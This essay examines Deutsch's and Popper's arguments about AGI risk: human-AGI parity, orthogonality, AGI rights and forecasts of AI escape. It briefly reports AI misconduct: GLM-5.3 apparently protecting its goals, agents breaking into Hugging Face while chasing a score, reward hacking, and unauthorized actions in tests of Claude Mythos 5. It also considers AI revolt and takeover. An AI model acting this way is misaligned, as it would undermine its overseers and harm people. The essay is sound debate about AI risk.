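Suppose an AGI thinks 100 times as fast as a person. If a person would spend 90% of a task waiting, the AGI finishes it only 1.1 times as fast, but if the person would spend 10% of it waiting, the AGI finishes about nine times as fast. Looking for flaws in software is more like the second case.

Deutsch answers that people can use the fast hardware too. Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, critical rationalists who host the podcast Increments, disagree about how much this helps. In a conversation reproduced in Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, Masrani argues that a person with a laptop already thinks at the speed of silicon, and that the step from there to an AGI is small. Chugg replies that people still do most of their creative thinking in their heads, "at the speed of meat". Deep Dish, which accepts Deutsch's central idea, sides with Chugg and adds that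 a good Popperian should expect a fast thinker to make a lot of progress by thought alone, especially one that had already read every book.

Chugg seems to be right. A laptop helps people calculate faster, but it doesn't help them work out sooner what to calculate. For that, they would have to improve their brains, which Patel doubts will be easy. Whoever runs an AGI could move it to faster chips as soon as they went on sale, but nobody knows how to do the same with a brain. Even if people could eventually catch up, they might not do so before a conflict.

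In the blog post *Scott Aaronson on AI safety* (2022), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes the same complaint more rudely. If being universal explainers meant that robots couldn't wipe us out, he says, it would also mean that he couldn't lose at chess to Magnus Carlsen. An anonymous commenter fairly objected that Deutsch never argued that people couldn't lose. Deutsch claims that humans and AGIs will be equal "in every important sense". He could also reply that Häggström would easily beat Carlsen with the help of a chess program, but only if Häggström had the program before the game started and Carlsen played without one.

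So parity gives people a good reason not to think of an AGI as a god, because they could in principle learn whatever it knew. Parity gives them much less reason to expect to win a month-long fight against one.

### Could a genius be a contented slave?

In Walker's transcript, Pinker asks Deutsch why a powerful computer should care whether it is a slave. People used to say that human slaves were happy because they had what they needed. Pinker says this was false of human beings but might be true of a machine whose goals didn't resemble ours. Deutsch answers that he wouldn't call such a machine general: "if we want it to be creative, then it can't be obedient." Pinker thinks it could be creative about a melody or a medical cure without wanting freedom in every part of its existence.

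Pinker was relying on an idea he traced to Hume, that what a mind wants is separate from how well it thinks. In his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom named the modern version the *orthogonality thesis*. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The thesis is about which minds are possible and doesn't predict which ones people will build. Bostrom uses it to warn that a brilliant machine might want something terrible or pointless. Pinker, who thinks the stories about paperclips are preposterous, uses the same idea to suggest that a brilliant machine might be happy to do as we ask.

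Deutsch rejects the thesis because he thinks goals are ideas like any others, which a creative mind keeps criticizing and improving. His uranium example showed at most that a creative system must be free to change its intermediate aims. *First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk* says more about final aims. It accepts that an AGI's goals would be ideas, that the AGI could criticize them, and that they would probably change. It then asks what the AGI would use to criticize them.

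Its example is a student who wonders whether to become a doctor. He may ask whether he would be happy, how much he would earn, how many lives he would save, or whether he only wants to please his parents. Each question tests the goal against something else he cares about. If somebody told him to paint things orange instead so that the world would contain more orange things, the reasoning would be valid but wouldn't motivate him, because he doesn't care how much orange there is. He can question his other goals too, but only by using further goals. Eventually he must reach either goals he values for their own sake or a circle of goals that support one another.

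Some goals therefore survive criticism well. Most people would refuse a pill that permanently removed their concern for others, because they care now about what they might do afterwards. *First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk* speculates that many psychopaths would refuse a pill that gave them this concern. Similarly, an AGI that cared only about paperclips could consider any new goal you suggested, but it would judge the goal by whether adopting it would lead to more paperclips. It would never find a reason to give up its original goal, even though nobody had locked that goal in place.

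Fallibilists can't easily say that such a mind is impossible, since they believe that a computer can run any program and that thinking is a kind of program. They could say that nobody will build one. Deutsch also writes that nobody can prove, from an AGI's starting state, what it will never think. That may be so, but an AGI could still keep a goal even if nobody can prove that it will.

His other reply is that forcing a mind to use its creativity for only one purpose makes it worse at dealing with unforeseen difficulties. Some historical evidence supports this. The Nazis drove out many of Germany's best physicists for being Jewish or having Jewish relatives, and several of them went on to help America build the atomic bomb. But German engineers working for the same regime built the first long-range ballistic missile, so a fanatical aim can be a handicap without doing much to protect everyone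 else.

If creativity excludes obedience, nobody can give an AGI a lasting goal, whether good or bad, so one that started out kind might reason its way to different goals. The little evidence so far suggests otherwise, since GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting its goals rather than revising them.

### Do better explanations make better people?

Deutsch has a reason to expect an AGI's goals to improve. In an interview with Naval Ravikant and Brett Hall, he said, "All evils are due to lack of knowledge" (Naval, 2024, *The Deutsch Files III*). If so, a mind that keeps finding and correcting its errors will find its moral errors too.

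This requires some form of *moral realism*, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. On this view, people who defended slavery were mistaken, much like people who thought the sun went round the Earth. The usual objection comes from Hume, who observed that facts about what *is* the case never logically imply what anyone *ought* to do.

Deep Dish recounts Deutsch's two-part answer. First, facts don't logically imply moral principles, but they don't imply scientific theories either, so it is unfair to demand more of morality than of physics. Second, although a fact can't disprove a moral principle, it can ruin the explanation that people give for it. A bestselling book by an enslaved person would not contradict the claim that God intended black people to be slaves. But it would embarrass anybody who had explained slavery by saying that black people were incapable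 of more, and it might make them wonder what else they had got wrong.

Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, published his life story in 1845. It sold thousands of copies within months and changed many minds in the North. Slavery in the United States ended twenty years later, after a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people. On Deutsch's view, the slaveholders were universal explainers. They had access to the better explanation, but most of them used their creativity to argue against it.

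Even if moral truths exist, they can protect people only if an AGI discovers them before it does serious damage. Lance Bush, a psychologist who replied to Deep Dish, questions whether criticism would lead different minds to the same values. He suggests that people could argue about music forever and keep only the best arguments without ending up with the same taste. The comparison may be unfair to morality, where people do sometimes discover that they were wrong about something that matters to them. But Bush is right to put the burden of proof on those who expect values to converge.

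To be safe, an AGI must also care whether its acts are wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether somebody can sincerely judge that an act is wrong and feel no reluctance to do it. Motivational internalists think that such a person hasn't made a moral judgement and is only repeating what others call wrong. Their view doesn't help much in practice, because an AGI that could predict exactly which acts people would condemn, and explain why, would be just as dangerous if its predictions didn't count as moral judgements.

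One view that influenced Deep Dish offers a way around this. The philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette holds that goodness is a property of experience, so anyone who suffers knows directly that suffering is bad. This would apply to an AGI only if it could suffer. Deutsch is sure that it could, because he thinks there is nothing in a brain but computation. Pinker thinks nobody can ever settle the question. In any case, many cruel people have been in pain, so knowing that one's own pain is bad isn't enough to make someone care about other people's.

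*First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk* recounts a fallibilist's suggestion that even AGIs interested only in understanding the universe would keep human civilization going, because they would need to learn how to cooperate and our politics would be worth studying. The reply is that they could read our history books, take control, and keep a few of us for experiments. People who want to be reassured tend to look for a reason why an AGI might spare us, but they need a reason why it would prefer sparing us to anything else it could do.

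The same document traces human morality to instincts such as empathy, a sense of fairness and a wish for other people's good opinion, which came from our particular evolution and which an AGI might not have. That is probably too gloomy about an AGI trained on human writing, which would at least start with human ideas about right and wrong. Rawlette and Bush leave open whether it would hold those ideas or only know about them.

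### Rights and upbringing

Deutsch proposes treating an AGI as a person from the start, rather than relying on morality to develop on its own. He told Walker that creating an AGI without giving it the means to join our society would be a crime against humanity, as well as against the AGI. It should have full human rights and the same place in the culture as anyone else. Its first property would be the computer it ran on, and if it worked for somebody, it would have the rights of an employee. Countries would have to adjust their education laws and decide how many votes a person has after copying himself, but Deutsch thinks they could manage this with some goodwill.

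The alternative, he writes, is slavery, and sooner or later some of the slaves would rebel, as would be their moral right. He concedes that "AGIs could be very dangerous—exactly as humans are," and that even a free society would have AGI criminals. He claims only that members of an open society have no inherent tendency to violence.

An AGI with rights could still be subject to the law. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that an AGI could not be punished, because it could always restore itself from a backup. Deutsch answers that a running copy needs a computer, which costs money, so courts could fine an AGI as they fine people. For the same reason, he doubts that AGIs would multiply very fast. But he also told Naval and Hall that he could probably write an AGI on the computer he already has, if he knew how. If that guess is right, a copy would need only an ordinary computer, and billions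 of those already exist.

Copying also undermines Deutsch's most encouraging statistic. He told Pinker that at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society. That is a guess about human children, but if it applied to AGIs, a million of them raised separately would have about a 1% chance of including a dangerous one, which 999,999 decent ones would outnumber. If someone instead raised a single AGI and copied it a million times, the chance of danger would be only one in 100 million, but all million would then be dangerous together. Deutsch thinks most AGIs wouldn't want to be copied, since a clone would compete with them for the same jobs, but an AGI planning a revolt might want copies.

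Häggström makes a different argument against the policy. One of his readers had quoted the claim that designing an AGI to be friendly amounts to mind control, which makes it a slave. Häggström replied that by this reasoning, children are slaves too if their parents succeed in bringing them up to share their values. The reader said that aligned AGIs wouldn't have goals of their own. Häggström answered that nobody chooses their goals from nothing, and that we are content to call our goals ours even though they come from our genes, our upbringing and everything else that has happened to us.

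Deutsch accepts more of this comparison than Häggström might expect. He thinks ordinary schooling is too much like mind control, because it aims at obedience and at copying existing ideas into the next generation. In his view, adults should talk to children, warn them and offer them things, but not force them to learn. So he accepts parental influence, but distinguishes persuading somebody, who can answer back, from making it impossible for them to answer back.

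That distinction is real, but training an AI doesn't clearly belong on either side of it. Developers train a network until it gives the answers they want, and it has no chance to object. But babies have no say in their genes either. Perhaps what matters is whether the finished mind can question what its makers gave it. If it can, Häggström is right that its makers did it no wrong by starting it off with decent values, but they also can't be sure it will keep those values.

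Giving AGIs rights has two practical weaknesses as a policy. First, an AGI that cared only about paperclips would want rights only as a way to get more paperclips, so the policy would remove only the grievances of AGIs that wanted to live among other people. Second, people would have to know when they had made an AGI. Deutsch expects to recognize one on sight, but he offers no test, and a company that profited from a model would have a financial reason not to see it as a person. On his own account, an honest mistake could therefore start the slave revolt. It would also be dangerous to give rights to a machine that only seemed like a person, because people would then find it harder to switch off.

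Pinker would rather build tools than rivals. Deep Dish, though sympathetic to Deutsch, comes to much the same conclusion and expresses the hope that people will get very capable AI tools and fail, at least for now, to create a successor species.

### The two halves together

Fallibilists argue that an AI that can't create new explanations can't escape human control, and that an AI that can create them is a person like any other. Together, these claims are supposed to cover every possible AI.

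| Can an AI without explanatory creativity escape? | Is an AI with it more dangerous than people are? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | AI brings no new kind of danger. People can still misuse it, some AGIs will be criminals, and AGIs that people enslave may revolt. |
| No | Yes | People are safe from losing control until somebody builds a creative AI, so they badly need to know when that happens. |
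| Yes | No | The dangerous AIs are the uncreative ones. Moral arguments and civil rights are wasted on them. |
| Yes | Yes | Neither half gives any reassurance. |

Even the top row offers only a policy, with no guarantee that it would work. A successful slave revolt by AIs would clearly be a loss of control, and whether it happened would depend on how wisely people behaved. Their treatment of human slaves gives reason to doubt that they would behave wisely enough.

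An AI might also be creative about *means* without being creative about *ends*. It would need the first to escape, for example by finding a way round a countermeasure that nobody had described, and the second to be a reasonable neighbour, willing to give up a bad goal. Deutsch thinks these are a single ability, which a mind has completely or not at all. But if creativity comes in degrees or parts, an AI could be inventive enough to beat people and too rigid for them to persuade. Some critical rationalists partly concede this. They agreed with the summary of their view in *First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk*, which allows that a powerful AI might get stuck on a set of bad ideas, as people do in a neurosis, and do a lot of damage before it got unstuck.

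## Does the unpredictability of knowledge rule out forecasts of AI escape?

Whether people keep control of AI depends partly on what people and AIs discover over the coming years. Popper argued that nobody can predict discoveries, and therefore nobody can predict the course of history. Some of his followers conclude that forecasts of AI escape are prophecies, even when they include graphs.

### Popper's argument

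In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper attacked the belief that history follows laws or trends from which scholars can foretell its long-term course. His main example was Marx's theory that capitalism must collapse and give way to socialism. Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, quotes the five statements in which Popper summed up his case in 1957. In slightly simpler words, they are:

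1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of human history.
4. There can therefore be no theory of history that yields predictions as theories in physics do.
5. Historicism, as Popper called the belief he was attacking, therefore aims at something impossible.

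Popper's short defence of the second statement was that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* gives the example of the internet. Anyone who had known in 1957 exactly how it would work would already have made the discovery. Popper later published a formal proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. If he was right, an AI can't foresee its own discoveries either.

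*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates the third statement with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because the population was outgrowing the food supply. Malthus couldn't have known how much more food later discoveries would let farmers grow. Marx had the further problem that capitalists could read his books, learn about capitalism's weaknesses and correct them.

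Popper immediately limited his conclusion. He accepted that people can predict what will happen under stated conditions, as economists sometimes do. Astronomers can also predict eclipses unconditionally, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper thought they could do so only because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, while human society has none of these properties.

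Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper made his second statement true by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever we don't know yet, it follows that we don't have it now, but not that there will be any. The criticism is logically fair, though hardly anyone doubts that people will make discoveries. A more damaging point is that some people in the early twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build one. Popper's argument rules out knowing the content of a discovery in advance, but we may still be able to guess that somebody will make it and what it will do.

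### The quarrel over AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. In one ending the AI escapes control and kills everyone, and in the other a few people end up with enormous power.

Brett Hall, who hosts a podcast about Deutsch's ideas, had already described "AGI Doomerism" as a kind of prophecy. Hall (2023) wrote that prophecy is an attempt to predict the growth of knowledge, which is inherently unpredictable, and that pessimism naturally follows. He later made a long series of videos criticizing *AI 2027*. People who share his view say the scenario would still be flawed if the forecasters admitted that their dates may be wrong, because they would still be assuming that the necessary discoveries will come.

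This criticism has some merit, because the scenario relies on AI systems making a series of research advances that nobody could describe in 2025. Marcus, in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, adds that people overestimate how likely vivid, concrete stories are. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the story has only an 11% chance of coming true. But a forecast can still be right about the outcome even if nearly every detail is wrong, since other sequences of events may lead to the same outcome.

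Hall also holds that all predictions involving people are prophecies. Masrani, in *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, replies that he can safely predict his landlord will be upset if he stops paying rent. He thinks Popper's argument covers only the future course of history. He accepts as legitimate a forecast by Javier Milei, now president of Argentina, that inflation would reach 150%, or even 450%, if the country lifted its currency controls without a surge of confidence. He rejects Milei's undated prediction of a technological singularity. Masrani also predicted that Hall would either rebut him or change his mind, and four hours later Hall published a response he had written in advance.

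By Masrani's standard, *AI 2027* has the clear virtue of giving dates, so anyone will be able to see by the end of 2027 whether its main event has happened.

In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Saffron Huang argues that trying to predict AI outcomes accurately makes good outcomes less likely. The example of Marx's capitalists suggests that a believable warning may instead help, by leading people to prevent what it describes. The AI Futures Project seems to want its scenario to have this effect. According to Foster's *Automating Humanity's Doom*, the project followed the scenario in July 2026 with *AI 2040: Plan A*, an outline of how things could go well.

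### Putting a number on doom

Many people who worry about AI state their "p(doom)", the probability they give to AI causing human extinction. Deutsch told Walker that asking for this number is a trap. Someone who answers zero is claiming that no evidence could change their mind. Someone who answers one in a million will be told that this is far too high a risk of ending civilization, so everyone must do whatever the questioner says. Deutsch thinks the number describes only what someone believes, and that the probability of the event itself is unknowable because it depends on countless unknown forces.

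The trap works only if the loss is infinite. If eight billion people face a one-in-a-million chance of death, the expected number of deaths is 8,000, which would justify a lot of spending but not an unlimited amount. Deutsch's worry is more serious if the count includes everyone who might live in the future, because a millionth of the hundred billion trillion lives in the title of Masrani's essay is still a hundred thousand trillion. The dispute is then about how much weight to give possible future people, and refusing to name a probability doesn't settle it.

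Pinker was less critical of such numbers. He told Walker that having to bet on a belief discourages people from telling exciting stories, though he agreed that in cases of "spectacular ignorance" people may just be picking numbers at random.

Deutsch also compared AGI safety researchers to "starship safety" researchers, who can't say what will be dangerous about starships because nobody knows what technology the ships will use. He exempted research on the safety of present AI, which he considers ordinary engineering. That is a large exemption, because it includes research on the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. He also thought it reasonable to discuss what would happen *if* somebody built a computer that did certain things, which covers much of what AGI safety researchers do.

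### Predicting the winner without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on AI doom, points out in *Belief in Intelligence* that one can predict an outcome without being able to predict any of the steps. He doesn't know what moves Garry Kasparov will make but expects him to beat a lesser grandmaster. When a friend drives him to the airport through a strange city, he can predict that they will end up at the airport without being able to predict any of the turns.

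Chess players even have a formula for this. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Kasparov's highest rating was about 2,850. We can calculate from this, without knowing his next idea, that he could expect to score 81% against a grandmaster rated 2,600 and more than 99.9% against an amateur rated 1,600.

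*David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, a LessWrong post, uses a similar argument against a talk in which Deutsch said that probability doesn't apply to the future. You know that a good chess program will beat you even though you can't predict its moves. If you could predict them, you would play as well as it does.

The argument refutes the claim that unpredictable ideas always make the outcome unpredictable. It does much less to show that an AI would win. Ratings come from many earlier games under the same rules, but humanity has no record of contests with superhuman AIs. Yudkowsky also says that he must know what his friend wants and trust him to plan well and know the city. People don't know what a future AI would want or how well it would cope with human resistance.

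Fallibilists can't dismiss this kind of reasoning altogether, though, because they rely on it themselves. When they say that inventive people will defeat an uncreative AI with countermeasures nobody has thought of yet, they are predicting who will win without knowing how.

### Does not knowing make us safe?

The economist Tyler Cowen has doubted that inventing protection is as easy as destroying things, but he still thinks we should press ahead with AI. He argues that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, so extinction is only one of many distant possibilities. He thinks our inner Hayekian or Popperian should pull us away from worrying about it.

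Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, uses the term *safe uncertainty fallacy* for the argument that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. In his Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he gives the example of a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth. We would have no idea what it would do, and we would be very worried. Past cases don't help much, because people can choose cases that support either side. About a hundred major inventions have not killed humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But Alexander says that a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, which suggests a risk near 100%.

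Alexander goes too far when he adds that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it a probability of 50%. Under that rule, if you knew nothing about the starship, you would have to give a 50% chance each to the aliens killing us, enslaving us and ignoring us, which adds up to 150%. Neither optimists nor pessimists can derive a probability from ignorance alone. A comment on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the Inevitable Turn in Human History* makes the better point that if we were really so uncertain, the optimists would become more pessimistic and the pessimists more optimistic.

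If an AI would need a new explanation to escape, then AI resembles Deutsch's starship, which nobody knows how to build. Otherwise, it resembles Alexander's starship, which is already on its way.

If an AI could escape without creating new explanations, Popper's argument that we can't predict future knowledge wouldn't apply to the AI's side of the forecast, because the AI would be using knowledge that already exists. A forecaster could study what models do with that knowledge and how closely people watch them. People might still surprise the AI with new defences, but by Popper's argument nobody can promise that they will think of them in time.

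If an AI would need a new explanation to escape, nobody can foresee what that explanation would be, when an AI might have it, or what the defence would be. Popper's argument therefore undermines confident forecasts of escape and of safety equally. Deutsch told Walker that he saw no sign of AGI on the horizon and guessed that it was a very long way off. But he also holds that AGI may be only one idea away, and that nobody can predict when someone will have an idea.

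### Could anything refute a prediction of doom?

Popper's followers also care whether a theory makes predictions that could turn out to be false. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AIs trained by present methods will have preferences very different from ours, and that once they are powerful enough they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded an AI company called Mechanize, say in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that this theory makes no testable predictions about the AIs that come before superintelligence.

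Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence of its real motives, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that, by the same reasoning, one could suspect a co-worker who brings homemade cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares also count chatbots' bad behaviour as evidence of alien drives, but their examples include blackmail, cheating and antisemitism, all of which existed among humans long before computers.

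One commenter on the essay replied that the case for AI risk has to rest largely on logic, because some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems. Another said that an AI could be dangerous without having alien preferences, since a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too. Both replies are reasonable, but if the first means that good behaviour by today's models can't count as evidence against the theory, it is hard to see how their bad behaviour can count as evidence for it.

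The claim "An AI will one day escape" is unfalsifiable in the strict sense, because no amount of waiting could refute it. "No AI will ever escape" is falsifiable, but only by an escape, which would be the disaster itself. People who want a safer way to learn have to test claims about smaller, earlier failures.

Some of that evidence has arrived since the essay appeared. In November 2025 Barnett and colleagues wrote that the most plausible future risks were those with direct precedents in existing systems, such as reward hacking (gaming the grader). Eight months later, the attack on Hugging Face provided another precedent. By the essay's standard, there is now a plausible risk that agents will exceed their limits in pursuit of a score, though the incident doesn't show that AIs will kill everyone.

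The essay also says people will be able to correct problems as they appear, because AIs will pass through many stages between powerless and unstoppable. It points out that Microsoft is already hard to shut down but can't take over the world. Expecting such corrections is sensible, but it is also a forecast, and it assumes that the problems will be visible at those stages and that people will respond to them.

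### What forecasters can still do

Pinker's best evidence for forecasting comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that pundits with big ideas make worse forecasts than people who gather data, put a number on their beliefs and adjust it as they learn more. Such a forecaster might start a prediction about terrorism from the number of attacks in the past five years. Deutsch told Walker that he would trust explanations instead, but he conceded that extrapolating a trend is sometimes a kind of explanatory knowledge.

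Masrani warns that trends stop. A child who grows one foot in the first year and two in the second won't be fifty feet tall at fifty. We know this because we understand why children stop growing, so the best trends to extrapolate are those whose causes we understand.

A comment on *My AI Predictions for 2027* says that *AI 2027* relies heavily on METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete, where length means how long the task takes a person. If the length is now L₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it will be

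L = L₀ × 2^(t/d)

Suppose that AI can now do tasks that take a person one day, and that forecasters disagree about whether this length doubles every seven months or every four. They would predict tasks of about three days or eight days for next year, and about one year or ninety years for five years from now. Even if the trend continues, a disagreement that hardly matters for next year's forecast makes the five-year forecast almost useless. The notes to *Is P(Doom) Meaningful?*, a debate with Masrani and Chugg, cite data suggesting that forecasts in general become unreliable more than a year ahead.

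The unpredictability of knowledge need not rule out longer forecasts if they are conditional. Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that predicting dangerous AI differs from predicting the climate only in degree. Masrani replies that climate scientists rely on physical laws, while AI forecasters have only trends. He is right about the physics, but the temperature in 2100 also depends on how much carbon dioxide people emit, and therefore on what they invent. Climate scientists therefore estimate how much warming would follow if emissions took a certain path.

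AI forecasters can do something similar. If someone repeats the British tests in which Claude Mythos 5 had internet access, using the same model and safeguards, they can expect very roughly one run in five to include unauthorized actions that affect real people or organizations. A new model or safeguard would need a new measurement.
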